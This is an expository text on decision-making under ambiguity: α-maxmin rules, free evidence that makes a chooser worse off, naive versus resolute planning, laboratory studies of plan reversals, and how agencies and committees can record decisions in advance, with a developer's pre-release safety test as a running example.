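Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays 3 for heads and −1 for tails, so it is worth 1 on average. A second event, unrelated to the coin, has a probability q that could be anything from 0 to 1. Before deciding on the bet, the chooser can hear a free signal, "match" or "no match". The signal is "match" if the coin landed heads and the event happened, or if the coin landed tails and the event didn't.

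The probability of a match is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is 1/2 whatever q is. The probability of heads and a match is ½q, so after "match" the probability of heads is q. After "no match" it is 1 − q. Because q can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads, which was exactly 1/2, now ranges from 0 to 1 in either case.

The bet's expected utility then ranges from −1 to 3. With α = 0.8 it scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so the chooser declines it and gets 0. Without the signal she would have taken a bet worth 1. The free signal therefore leaves her worse off by 1, and if she foresees this she will give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid hearing it.

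This happens for every α above 0.75. Bold choosers have the opposite problem. If the bet pays 1 for heads and −3 for tails, it is worth −1 at the start, so everyone turns it down. After the signal it scores 1 − 4α, so anyone with α below 0.25 takes it.

The payoffs of 3 and −1 come from Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). In their version, ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten to each, in an unknown arrangement. A fair coin determines which urn someone draws a marble from, and the bet is that the marble is black. Learning which urn was chosen has the same effect as hearing whether the coin matches the event.

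Discarding priors that predicted the evidence badly doesn't help here, because every prior gave each signal a probability of 1/2. Choosing the set of priors more carefully doesn't help much either. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that someone who accepts that fair coins exist and insists on always avoiding dilation has to give up ranges of probabilities altogether.

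The signal is worth nothing to a resolute chooser, but it does her no harm, because she bets whatever she hears.

### What the developer's test is worth

A clean result narrows the developer's range rather than dilating it, but the test can still be worthless to her. With α = 1/2 and no safer project available, releasing the model without a test scores 25. How much the test adds to that score depends on how she plans.

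| How she plans | What she does with the test | Most she would pay for it | What it adds to her original starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Releases whatever it shows | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sophisticated, with no way to commit | Releases whatever it shows | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | Shelves on a warning | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Scores each stage afresh | Releases whatever it shows | 0.98 | 0 |

The developer in the last row would pay the most for a test, even though she will ignore the result, because the mere presence of a test raises her score for "release regardless". The naive developer would also pay for the test, but only because she wrongly expects to act on a warning. An outside observer therefore can't take either developer's spending on tests as a sign of caution.

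A test can have negative value for a developer. If she uses maximum-likelihood updating and has α = 0.25, she scores releasing the model without a test at 27.5. If she runs the test, she will shelve the model after a warning, and she scores that plan at 26.15 before testing. Unless she can commit to ignoring the warning, she would accept a loss of up to 1.35 to avoid the test.

A sophisticated developer with α = 1/2 who updates prior by prior could look for a better test instead of a way to bind herself. If the test gave false alarms for 5% of safe models instead of 10%, a warning would raise the top of her range to 2/3. Releasing would then score about −3.3, so she would shelve the model without having to bind herself. The better test is worth about 1.7 to her, while the original is worth nothing. A test's value to her jumps from 0 to about 1.25 when the false-alarm rate falls below roughly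 6.7%.

Running the original test twice does better still if the errors are independent. After two warnings her range is 0 to 0.9 and releasing scores −15, so she will follow through on a plan to shelve the model only if both runs give a warning. This plan scores 27.55 at the start. She doesn't need to commit to the second run in advance, because after a first warning, releasing at once scores 5, while running the test again and obeying it scores 18.5. A run with the option of a repeat is worth 2.55 to her, although a single run is worth nothing. The second run is worth less if a fault in the equipment could cause both warnings.

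### The dispute over refusing free evidence

People who assign exact probabilities can also want to avoid evidence. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that refusing evidence can be a rational way to pursue one's goals when the risk of being misled outweighs the possible gain. Evidence misleads someone here when it leads them to an action that turns out worse than the one they would otherwise have taken.

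Allais's choices give an example. The risk-weighted chooser from the previous section scored the certain $1 million at 1 and the lottery at 0.99, but preferred the lottery once she learned that the 89% event hadn't occurred. If she will find out about that event before choosing, she will in effect get the lottery. She would rather choose first, and would give up as much as about 0.01 on the same scale to do so. She is avoiding the 1% chance that the news leads her to turn down $1 million and get nothing.

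Buchak suggested that such a chooser might still have a duty to gather the evidence for the sake of accurate beliefs, even when this is bad for her practical goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, reply that caution of Buchak's kind undermines this duty too. In their example, someone gives a claim a probability of 0.65, and some evidence is equally likely to raise this to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6. The evidence could move her towards the truth or away from it. If r(p) = p², keeping 0.65 scores −0.455 and looking at the evidence scores −0.470 on one of the accuracy measures they consider suitable for her, where 0 is perfect, so she should not look if accuracy is her only goal.

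Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether this counts against Buchak's rule or in favour of sometimes avoiding evidence. They prove that every cautious chooser of this kind faces such cases, and that the cases arise when the evidence is weak. A chooser refuses evidence for practical reasons only when it is strong enough to change the action but not decisive. Many real safety tests probably provide evidence of that strength, so the practical problem seems more pressing.

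Bradley and Steele respond to the problem for ranges of probabilities by changing the decision rule. They doubt that paying to avoid free evidence could be worthwhile, since a sensible person could ignore evidence that didn't help. They favour a permissive rule, under which the chooser may take any option unless another has a higher expected utility under every prior. This rule can allow her to refuse free evidence but never requires her to.

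The proof uses Good's theorem. Under each prior, some action is best after each result, and the permissive rule allows all of these actions. So for any given prior, the chooser might, after looking, make the choices that are best under that prior. By Good's theorem, those choices are at least as good, on average under that prior, as not looking. It is therefore impossible for looking to be worse under every combination of prior and later choices.

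Looking does not win outright even though every prior favours it, and Bradley and Steele explain why by picturing the priors as members of a committee. One member is sure that the first urn holds all the black marbles, and another is sure that the second one does. Each would want to learn which urn it is if she could then decide alone. But if the committee uses maximin, both members know it will decline the bet whichever urn it is, so they agree to pay to stay ignorant. Under the permissive rule, they can't predict the committee's choice. The first member values learning at 1.5 if the committee then bets only on the first urn and at −0.5 if it bets only on the second, while not learning is worth 1.

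Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for ranges of probabilities can do better than this. But their answer is little help to someone who has to decide. Under the permissive rule, the developer may run the test or skip it, and after a warning she may release the model or shelve it. Adding an α to settle these choices brings back the original problem.

Hill denies that maximin choosers refuse evidence that is really free. Hill argues that the usual argument that they do wrongly uses the same set of priors to value looking at the evidence and not looking. Agreeing to look changes what a person expects to learn, and if she is consistent in Hill's sense, this can change her set of priors too. Hill proves that such a chooser will accept information, whatever she has to choose between later, if and only if her set of priors after accepting would lie inside her set after declining.

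In Hill's example, the drug investor expects a one-third chance of hearing that the drug's performance is regular. Someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. If this adds to the news she already expects, she never does worse by accepting. If it replaces that news, she may decline, because accepting means giving up what she would otherwise have learned. A bet on regular performance then has a 1/3 chance of winning if she declines, but its lowest chance is 2/15 if she accepts.

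This is a good reason to ask what a new test would displace, such as a slower and more thorough one. It is less convincing for the fair coin, where the chooser wasn't expecting any other news. If she updates prior by prior, Hill's condition would require her to let the probability of heads range from 0 to 1 after she agreed to hear the signal but before she heard it. That would give her a reason to decline, but only because agreeing to listen had made her treat a coin she knows to be fair as if it might be completely biased.

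### A check before commissioning a test

Before paying for a safety test, people can write down what they would do without it, then work out the new range and the resulting action under their rule for each possible result. If no result would change the action, the test can't improve this decision, although other people may have a use for the results. The developer's single run couldn't change the action, but a run that is repeated after a warning could.

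If a result changes the action, the starting scores show whether the change is an improvement. It is not an improvement for the bettor who declines a good bet after either signal, so she should place the bet before listening.

Some results will change the action only if someone follows the plan against the chooser's later preference. That could be the chooser herself, if she is resolute, or an outside body that she can't overrule.

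## What people do in staged choice experiments

The value of a test to the developer depends on whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute. Researchers have tried to find out in the laboratory which type real people resemble and how often they reverse at all.

### How often people reverse

Bleichrodt and colleagues gave 157 subjects in Rotterdam a version of Ellsberg's urn, a bag of 200 numbered and coloured cards. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The even-numbered cards had the same mix. Subjects chose a colour to bet on for each case, an odd card or an even card, with a prize of €10. They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again.

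Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the mix. Betting on red both times wins on 66. But once a subject hears "odd", the chance of blue could be anywhere from 1% to 67%, while the chance of red is still 33%. This widening is dilation, as in the fair coin example. Hearing "even" has the same effect on the bet on yellow. An α-maxmin chooser with α above about 0.52 plans the blue and yellow bet, then switches to red. Odd and even are equally likely under every mix, so she switches under both prior-by-prior and maximum-likelihood updating.

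Before this, subjects had bet on unnumbered cards from a separate bag with the same proportion of red. Those bets showed who was ambiguity-averse and what each person chose without an earlier plan. Consequentialism says she should make the same choice after the announcement. Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Of the 66 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 21% violated each condition. If that 21% reflects carelessness or indifference, ambiguity aversion adds a lot to violations of dynamic consistency and little to violations of consequentialism.

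The figure of 47% probably understates how often ambiguity-averse people reverse. Eighteen of the 51 satisfied both conditions only by betting on red throughout, which gave up a 1 in 200 chance of winning, worth 5 cents. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that these subjects were taking a shortcut to avoid ambiguity and weren't especially attached to their plans. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who chose the better bet on blue and yellow, 17 switched to red after the announcement and 4 kept to their plan. Dominiak and co-authors found a similar pattern in 2012, though their subjects only imagined the news.

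Experiments also provide some evidence on how people update. Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, reports that Dominiak's study and an earlier one by Cohen and co-authors, which did not pay subjects for their choices, both found more support for prior-by-prior updating than for maximum likelihood updating. This agrees with the asset-price experiment described earlier.

Bleichrodt and colleagues did not tell subjects in advance that they would choose twice. Even a sophisticated subject therefore didn't know there would be a later choice to predict, so the experiment can't show how many people would have foreseen their reversal.

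### Telling a sophisticated chooser from a resolute one

Economists avoid asking subjects for their plans, for reasons Hey and Lotito (2007) explain in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*. Subjects have no incentive to answer honestly unless they must carry out the plan they state, and that requirement commits them in advance. The question may also prompt some people to plan when they otherwise would not have.

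Both of these types keep to their plans, so checking whether people do so doesn't separate them either. They differ in their first move. In one of Hey and Lotito's trees, a subject who goes down has a 25% chance of £31 and otherwise gets £1. If she goes up, she has a 25% chance of reaching a second choice, between a sure £30 and an 80% chance of £50, and otherwise gets nothing.

Suppose that at the start someone likes the plan to gamble best and the plan to take the sure £30 least, but at the second choice she would take the £30.

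- A naive chooser goes up, planning to gamble, and then takes the £30.
- A sophisticated chooser foresees this and goes down.
- A resolute chooser goes up and gambles.

The naive chooser ends up with a prospect that pays £1 less than the sophisticated chooser's, whichever way the first chance falls.

Choices in this tree alone can't distinguish the types, because an expected utility maximiser also goes down if she prefers the sure £30, and goes up and takes the gamble if she likes it enough. Hey and Lotito therefore asked 50 students in York to bid for the right to play each of 12 trees, shown in sets of four with 15 minutes per set. Bids can reveal foresight, because a sophisticated chooser values a tree according to what she will actually do later, while a naive one values it according to her plan. After the bidding, the experimenters drew one tree at random for each group of five students,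 and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid to play it.

In earlier experiments, people also gave different answers to the same question roughly 25% to 35% of the time. Hey and Lotito therefore classified each subject using all 24 of their choices and bids, rather than a single choice. They used a formula of the same form as Buchak's risk-weighted rule to work out what each type would choose and bid, then found which type best fitted the subject's responses.

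A resolute chooser is still hard to distinguish from an expected utility maximiser, because she never acts on her later preference. Even the tree that Hey and Lotito used to compare the sure £30 with the gamble began with a lottery, so a resolute chooser would have planned ahead there too. The evidence that she is resolute must come from how the fitted formula weights probabilities across all the trees. The separate bag that Bleichrodt and colleagues used tests this more directly, since it shows what a person prefers when she has no plan to keep.

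In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009), Hey and Panaccione replaced the either-or choices with amounts of money, which carry more information. Their 71 subjects in Rome divided €40 between Left and Right. The computer picked a side using known odds, and subjects kept only the money they had placed there. They then divided that money between Left and Right again, and a second draw determined what they could earn. Each subject faced 27 such problems and received the earnings from one of them.

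The next table gives Hey and Panaccione's predictions for one set of preferences, in a problem where the chance of Left starts at 60% and rises to 80% after a first Left. It includes a myopic type, who treats every decision as if it were the last.

| Type | Placed on Left at first | Placed on Left again | Share of remaining money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 | 69% |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 | 81% |
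| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 | 69% |
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 | 69% |

The naive and resolute choosers start with the same division, but only the resolute one sticks to the plan to put 81% on Left the second time. The sophisticated chooser knows she will want to put 69% there and adjusts her first division to allow for it.

### Four studies, four different mixtures

Hey and Lotito classified 25 of their 50 subjects as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione classified 39 of their 71 subjects as resolute, 16 as sophisticated and the other 16 as naive or myopic. Both studies used known odds.

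Georgalos studied ambiguity with a transparent blower that kept 20 coloured balls in motion. Subjects could see all three colours but couldn't easily count the balls of each. In each of 60 problems, 58 subjects divided tokens among the colours, then learned one colour that had not come up. They lost the tokens they had placed on that colour and could redistribute the rest. Georgalos fitted the α-maxmin rule to their choices and rejected expected utility with Bayesian updating for 30 of the 58, using a strict (1%) test. Of those 30, 18 were sophisticated, 9 naive and 3 resolute.

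In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023) replaced the blower with software that shows squares flickering between two colours. They otherwise kept the structure of Hey and Panaccione's task, with 35 problems. Of 58 paid subjects in Bari, they classified 33 as expected utility maximisers, 21 as resolute, 3 as myopic and 1 as sophisticated.

The studies are easier to compare if we leave out the subjects whose choices fitted expected utility, for whom the types make no difference.

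| Study | Odds | Departed from expected utility | Naive or myopic | Resolute | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | Known | 28 of 50 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Hey and Panaccione | Known | 35 of 71 | 4 | 24 | 7 |
| Georgalos | Ambiguous | 30 of 58 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Caferra and colleagues (paid) | Ambiguous | 25 of 58 | 3 | 21 | 1 |

The last two studies both used ambiguity and got nearly opposite results, so ambiguity can't explain the disagreement. Time to think doesn't explain it well either. Hey and Lotito had expected resoluteness to be difficult, and suggested that 15 minutes with each set of trees had helped people settle on a plan. But Hey and Panaccione found an even larger share of resolute subjects with minimum waits of 45 seconds for the first decision and 15 seconds for the second.

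The definitions of the types explain some of it. Caferra and colleagues had no category for a naive chooser who plans the whole problem and then departs from the plan, so their method had to classify any such people as another type. In Georgalos's formula, the sophisticated chooser applies α to the chance of each announcement and then again to the chances that follow it. This is closer to scoring each stage anew than to sophisticated choice as described earlier. Someone could also fit the formula without predicting anything, because it typically has the chooser spread her tokens fairly evenly at first and bet more heavily on the more likely colour once she has some news. Many people might do that out of ordinary caution.

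The number of subjects assigned to each type also depends on the statistical method. When Georgalos chose the best-fitting type for each subject, 32 of the 58 were sophisticated and none were expected utility maximisers. Two standard corrections for the extra parameters in the α-maxmin rule reduced the sophisticated group to 24 or 18 and raised the expected utility group to 18 or 28. Under all three methods, the sophisticated group was larger than the naive group, which was larger than the resolute group. Hey and Panaccione found that for 35 of their 71 subjects, no type fitted significantly better than the others at the 5% level.

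Caferra and colleagues tested their method on simulated choosers whose type they knew. It wrongly labelled 38% of expected utility maximisers and 30% of sophisticated choosers as resolute. In their published estimates, the resolute model fits one paid subject far better than expected utility does, and another far worse. Yet both subjects' fitted probabilities are within 1% of a single estimate, which leaves so little ambiguity that the two models should predict almost the same choices. The study's split between resolute and expected utility subjects therefore seems unreliable.

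The comparison between paid and hypothetical choices also relies on small groups. Caferra and colleagues gave another 58 people the same problems without paying them for their choices. The resolute share was 24%, compared with 36% in the paid group; the expected utility share was 67%, compared with 57%; and the myopic share was 9%, compared with 5%. They conclude that money makes people more attentive to ambiguity. But with groups this small, a gap as large as the one in the resolute share would arise by chance about 16% of the time, and one as large as that in the expected utility share about 25% of the time. The unpaid subjects were also three years older on average.

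### Failing to predict an obvious choice

A simpler experiment gives stronger evidence about foresight because it requires almost no assumptions about people's preferences. *Do People Plan?* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2006) used decision trees in which the player goes up or down, chance intervenes, the player chooses again, and chance picks the final payoff. In one tree, the eight possible payoffs average £11.88 after going up and £9.25 after going down. But the player can avoid half of these payoffs at the second choice, and if she chooses sensibly, going up is worth £12.50 on average and going down £15. Down is better whatever her attitude to risk, because when the four remaining payoffs for each move are ranked from lowest to highest, each one for down is at least as good as its counterpart for up.

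*Are People in Groups More Farsighted than Individuals?*, an earlier draft by Bone, Hey and Suckling (2005), reports that the 55 people who played alone made the better second choice 214 times out of 220, so their later behaviour was easy to predict. Yet they made the better first choice only 34% of the time, while guessing would have got it right 50% of the time. They seem to have been drawn to the half of the tree with the higher average payoff, although that average included payoffs they would never choose. They did not improve over four attempts.

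Bone and colleagues also tested 26 pairs, in which one person made the first choice and the other made the second. Both received the same payoff, so they had no conflict of interest. First players still chose correctly only 31% of the time. In a third version, people had to commit to their second choices when they made the first. More than half still failed to plan ahead, though this group may have improved slightly with practice.

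These results make it doubtful that most people use backward induction, even in a tree with two choices. They also suggest that naivety isn't due only to people's trouble imagining their own future preferences, since the players were no better at predicting someone else's obvious choice.

### What small stakes can show

Mistakes in these experiments cost subjects little money. In Hey and Lotito's tree, a naive subject lost £1 compared with a sophisticated one, but only if she won the auction and the experimenters had drawn that tree. With 12 trees and five bidders, the average loss was less than 2 pence. Some subjects may have decided that careful planning wasn't worth the effort, so the experiments may overstate how often people would reverse when more is at stake.

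Larger stakes need not make people more consistent, though. They might lead people to think harder, but they might also make people more averse to ambiguity, which gives them more reason to reverse. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out a related problem: making ambiguity aversion more expensive in the laboratory would lead mildly averse people to choose as if they were neutral, hiding the preferences the experiment was meant to study.

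The odds were also far from those of a catastrophe. In Georgalos's blower, the rarest colour had a 20% chance. When Georgalos fitted expected utility to the choices, the median subject acted as if this chance were about 30%, and as if the 50% chance of the most common colour were only about 36%. People who misjudge moderate probabilities this much may treat a one-in-a-million risk quite differently, and these data don't show in which direction. The worst most subjects could do was win nothing, although Hey and Lotito's winning bidders could lose what they had paid. Nobody faced a loss that would have prevented all later choices.

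The subjects came from university laboratories, and none of these studies was designed to test professionals. They do establish that reversals occur among real people, even when the stakes are too small for panic or outside pressure to explain them. They are much weaker evidence that someone can be resolute in a catastrophic decision. Watching a subject keep a plan for a few minutes, with a few euros at stake, tells us very little about whether she would shelve a valuable project months later, after coming to believe that continuing was better.

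## Using such a rule in an organisation

The people in these experiments made both choices themselves, a few minutes apart. In an organisation, someone who had no part in the first choice may make the second one years later. That person sees the same figures but has no earlier resolution to keep, so an organisation can't count on being resolute in the way one person might be. Successors may also be unable to follow the plan because the money has been spent or the engineers who understood the site have left.

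Organisations also divide responsibility for the rule, usually with technical staff supplying the range of estimates and senior officials setting α. This seems sensible, since the range is about the world and α is a value judgment, but either group can cancel the effect of the other's choices.

### Farber's α-precautionary principle

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposed the α-maxmin rule for public agencies that face dangers they can't quantify. Farber, a legal scholar, wanted something between two existing approaches. US agencies mostly use risk assessment, which requires probabilities and so tends to leave out any danger that lacks them. The European Union favours the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, but which Farber regards more as sound advice than as a method of analysis. Under Farber's "α-precautionary principle", officials weigh the worst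 case against the benefits they would lose by giving up the best case. They answer three questions:

1. What is the best outcome plausible enough to be worth considering?
2. What is the worst?
3. How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing the two?

Farber supports the principle largely because politicians and the public can understand the questions involved, so elected or appointed officials can make the value judgments openly instead of leaving them inside an expert's model. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations, could publish a benchmark α and examine any agency that departed from it. Woo adds in *Comment on "Uncertainty"* that stating the forgone benefit makes such decisions easier to audit.

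In Farber's illustration, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion from some decision and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows how likely either model is to be right. Farber gives no values for α. If we set risk aversion aside, the harm scores α × 10 + (1 − α) × 1, or 1 + 9α, in billions of dollars:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the harm ($ billion) | 1 | 3.25 | 5.5 | 7.75 | 10 |

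A safeguard that cost $5 billion and removed the harm would be worth buying if α were above about 0.44. (Outcomes vary more under the second model, so a risk-averse agency would score its harm above 10.)

The experts can change this score as easily as the officials can. If they raised the upper estimate from $10 billion to $19 billion, an α of 0.25 would give 5.5, the same as an α of 0.5 with the original estimates. Farber's climate example is just as sensitive to the estimates. The worst case is a collapse of civilisation, which Farber values at $1,000 trillion, and the best is a $1 trillion benefit from warming. Even with α at 0.01, doing nothing scores as a loss of about $9 trillion. But Farber takes the worst case from an estimate of $10¹⁶, which is $10,000 trillion rather than $1,000 trillion. Correcting the figure raises the loss to about $99 trillion, nearly the same as keeping Farber's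 figure and raising α from 0.01 to 0.1.

Both the benefits and the dangers of nanotechnology could be very large. Farber thinks the principle would not justify stopping research on it, but would support safety studies and limits on public exposure until more is known.

The principle needs some care when a decision has several stages. Officials who answer the three questions with single outcomes are using the plain Hurwicz criterion, under which evidence that a catastrophe is less likely can't change the decision. The two-model version, which uses expected harms, has a similar weakness. If the agency allows each model a probability as high as 100%, no study can shift its opinion between them unless the agency drops one.

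The agency can avoid this by giving the pessimistic model a probability range of 10% to 90%. With α = 0.5, the harm still scores $5.5 billion. If a study then produces a result nine times as likely under the optimistic model as under the pessimistic one, the range falls to about 1% to 50%. The score falls to $3.3 billion, so the agency would no longer buy the $5 billion safeguard.

### When large benefits are at stake

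Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers the extreme case of α = 1, where regulators try to eliminate the worst outcome because they can't assign probabilities at all. The argument for doing so comes from the philosopher John Rawls and applies when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner, who extended the argument to environmental policy, compares an option that brings either $100 or a bullet with one that brings $50 or a slap on the wrist. He adds that the threat must be credible.

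Some economists object that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow such a rule. Sunstein replies that this objection relies on probabilities, and the rule is for situations where nobody has them. But he accepts that regulators rarely care as little about the gains as the rule requires. Eliminating the worst case for climate change right away would make energy much more expensive and increase poverty, and eliminating it for artificial intelligence would mean giving up large gains in health and safety.

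In one of Sunstein's examples, allowing a new technology would bring annual net benefits of between −$10 million and $2 billion, compared with a ban. Regulators who looked only at the worst case would ban it. Those using the Hurwicz criterion, with dollars as utility, would allow it at any α below about 0.995. In another example, one option could yield 10 or −5 and a second could yield 15 or −6. Looking only at the worst case favours the first, while the Hurwicz criterion favours the second if α is below 5/6.

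Sunstein points out that the answer should depend on what the gap between −5 and −6 means. If the gap is a matter of life and death, the utilities should reflect that. With −60 in place of −6, the second option wins only if α is below 1/12. An intermediate α therefore answers much of the objection, provided the utilities are right.

It is a weaker answer to Sunstein's point about multiple hazards. A society that pays to eliminate each of 20 possible catastrophes may have nothing left for dangers that are terrible but not catastrophic and are 90% likely. Farber's climate figures justify spending about $9 trillion on one hazard, even with α at 0.01. Spending that much on each of seven hazards would exceed the world's output in 2008, which Farber puts at $60.5 trillion. An agency should therefore score whole packages of measures against a budget rather than approve measures one at a time.

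Sunstein still thinks strong protection is reasonable when one option's worst case is far worse than the others', the gains are similar and waiting would be imprudent. But regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. They can often say, for instance, that a catastrophe has a probability between 1% and 5%, and then the α-maxmin rule on expected utilities is the better tool. They need neither α nor probabilities when a regulation's benefits exceed its costs across the whole range of estimates, as when it costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion.

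### The status of the US guidance

Farber wanted OMB to include tools of this kind in Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. The 2003 version suggested that agencies present a range of plausible scenarios and consider further research when they couldn't quantify how likely different scenarios were, but it didn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them afterwards (Farber, 2022, *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*). By 2022 Farber was offering α-maxmin as one of several tools, and wanted agencies at least to explain which they had used and why.

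*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed a different amendment. It argued that officials can't avoid acting as if they had probabilities, so they should estimate costs and benefits numerically and add a written justification where the numbers are weak. Officials who updated a single probability by Bayes' rule would avoid reversals, but those who merely act as if they had probabilities might still reverse themselves, as the developer did.

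OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023. The draft ran to 91 pages and expanded the guidance on several topics, including uncertainty (Hay and Xie, *Circular A-4*, 2023). OMB (2023) issued the final version that November, replacing the 2003 text. The Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to reinstate the 2003 version, so agencies are again subject to the text that Farber criticised. An agency that wants to use an α has no official benchmark for it and must defend its own figure.

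The argument over the guidance continues. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) supports a revision with some caveats. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) accuses agencies of overlooking key benefits of the rules they are now rolling back.

Such changes can affect a decision made in stages. A proposed rule reviewed in the summer of 2024 and again in February 2025 could have come under different guidance each time, even if nobody had learned anything new about its risks.

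### Consistent members, inconsistent group

A group can reverse its plans even if its membership stays the same and every member is consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* for choices over time, with no uncertainty and no α. The members share the same stream of benefits, and each discounts the future at a constant rate, which makes her consistent on her own, but some members are more patient than others.

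In one example, each day of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. The pair choose the option with the higher total value to the two of them.

- Ten units today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to them, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 7.5 + 12 = 19.5. They take the ten.
- Ten units tomorrow are worth 5 + 8 = 13, and 15 units the day after are worth 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35. They plan to wait for the 15.

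When tomorrow comes, the second choice has become the first, and they take the ten after all.

Jackson and Yariv's theorem covers any method of combining the members' utilities, subject to some technical conditions. If the group always respects a unanimous preference and is consistent over time, it must discount at the rate of one particular member. If no two members share a rate, that member is in effect a dictator. Majority voting doesn't avoid the problem, because unless a majority share the same discount rate, one plan can beat a second, the second can beat a third, and the third can beat the first.

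Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this definition of consistency also requires the group to rank future benefits in the same way on every date. Without that requirement, a group can keep to its plan by multiplying each member's weight by that member's own discount factor every period. After a day, Patience has 8/13 of the weight and Constantine 5/13, and they wait for the 15 units as planned.

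The same thing can happen when members disagree about risk. A committee of two might share the developer's utilities, with the first member putting the probability of danger at 0 and the second at 0.1. If they average their expected utilities, their scores are the same as hers with α = 1/2. They therefore plan to shelve the model on a warning, which scores 25.3, against 25 for releasing it regardless of the test. After a warning, the first member scores releasing at 30 and the second scores it at −20. The average is 5, so the committee releases the model, although neither member has changed her mind. The first wanted to release it whatever the test showed, and the second wanted to shelve it on a warning.

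Here the counterpart of Millner and Heal's remedy is to multiply each member's weight by the probability she gave to the result. The members gave a warning probabilities of 0.10 and 0.18, so their weights become about 0.36 and 0.64. Releasing then scores about −2.1, and the committee shelves the model as planned. The price is that a member loses influence whenever the evidence surprises her. The committee would have to agree to this before the test, because afterwards the member about to lose influence has a reason to object. (A board that uses maximin could instead add hypothetical experts, as Bastianello and colleagues propose, but it might then overrule its real ones.)

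### Recording the plan before the evidence arrives

An organisation can prevent many of these problems by writing down the whole decision in advance:

1. List the results people can foresee, including inconclusive ones, and how likely each would be if the danger were real and if it were not.
2. Record the range of estimates, who supplied it and the evidence for each end.
3. Record α, the utilities and the updating rule.
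4. Work out the new range and the best action for each result, and compare that action with the best plan at the start. If they differ, decide now whether to bind the later decision, find a better test or change the rule.
5. State who may change each entry, and when.
6. Reserve the money, staff and legal authority that each response would need.
7. Give a dated copy to someone outside the team.

In the ageing dam example, the chance of failure is between 2% and 10%, and α = 0.5. Inspectors will examine the dam before the operator sets the water level, and can report a crack, seepage alone or neither. Of dams that would fail within the decade, 60% show a crack, 30% seepage alone and 10% neither. For dams that would hold, the figures are 5%, 30% and 65%. (All these numbers are invented.) The table gives the range for the chance of failure after each result, using prior-by-prior updating.

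| Result | Chance of failure afterwards | Planned response | Would another α change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 20% to 57% | Drain | No |
| Seepage alone | 2% to 10% | Run half full | Yes: full below about 0.46, drain above about 0.67 |
| Neither | 0.3% to 1.7% | Run full | No |

The rule doesn't reverse on this tree at any α. The last column shows that after a crack or a clean inspection, every estimate in the range supports the same action, so nobody gains by arguing about α. After seepage, however, anyone who dislikes running half full can get a different answer by adjusting α.

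For the dam, the engineers might be allowed to change the range, but only on evidence about the dam. The board could change α, but a change made after seeing the result would apply only from the next decision, unless an outside reviewer agreed otherwise. Nobody could change the updating rule between the inspection and the decision. A new board or government may legitimately be more cautious than the last one, but it should say that this is why it is departing from the plan, and not present its caution as new evidence about the dam.

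A written reason for any departure should therefore separate new evidence from a changed weight. Phillips-Robins cites work by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who argues that having to give reasons can improve decisions and make officials more accountable. Recalculating the scores with one change at a time makes it harder to give a misleading reason. Suppose that after seepage the engineers raise the bottom of the range from 2% to 3%, the board raises α from 0.5 to 0.75, and the operator drains the dam "in light of new evidence". With the new range and the old α, running half full still scores highest, at 40.5 against 38 for draining, so the new evidence alone would not have changed the decision. With the old range and the new α, draining wins by 38 to 36, so the change in α was enough to alter it.

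Changing α after seeing a result is the plainest sign of failure, but people can get the same effect less visibly. They might extend one end of the range without new data, drop an expert whose estimate has become inconvenient, or switch from prior-by-prior updating to maximum likelihood. They might also reclassify the result, for example by calling slight seepage "neither", or repeat an inspection until it comes out well and report only the last one. An auditor with the dated copy can check for most of these. Without it, the auditor would have to infer the original α and range from past decisions, and different pairs can fit the same decisions, as the example of Ann and Ben showed.

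### When something unforeseen happens

Holding an operator strictly to the recorded plan can lead to a worse choice when the decision tree leaves something out. Suppose engineers trace the seepage to a burst water main, so the chance of failure is the same as after a clean inspection. Running full would score about 90, but an operator who kept to the planned response would get only 57. The planned response could also be too risky, for example if a landslide upstream made even a half-full dam dangerous.

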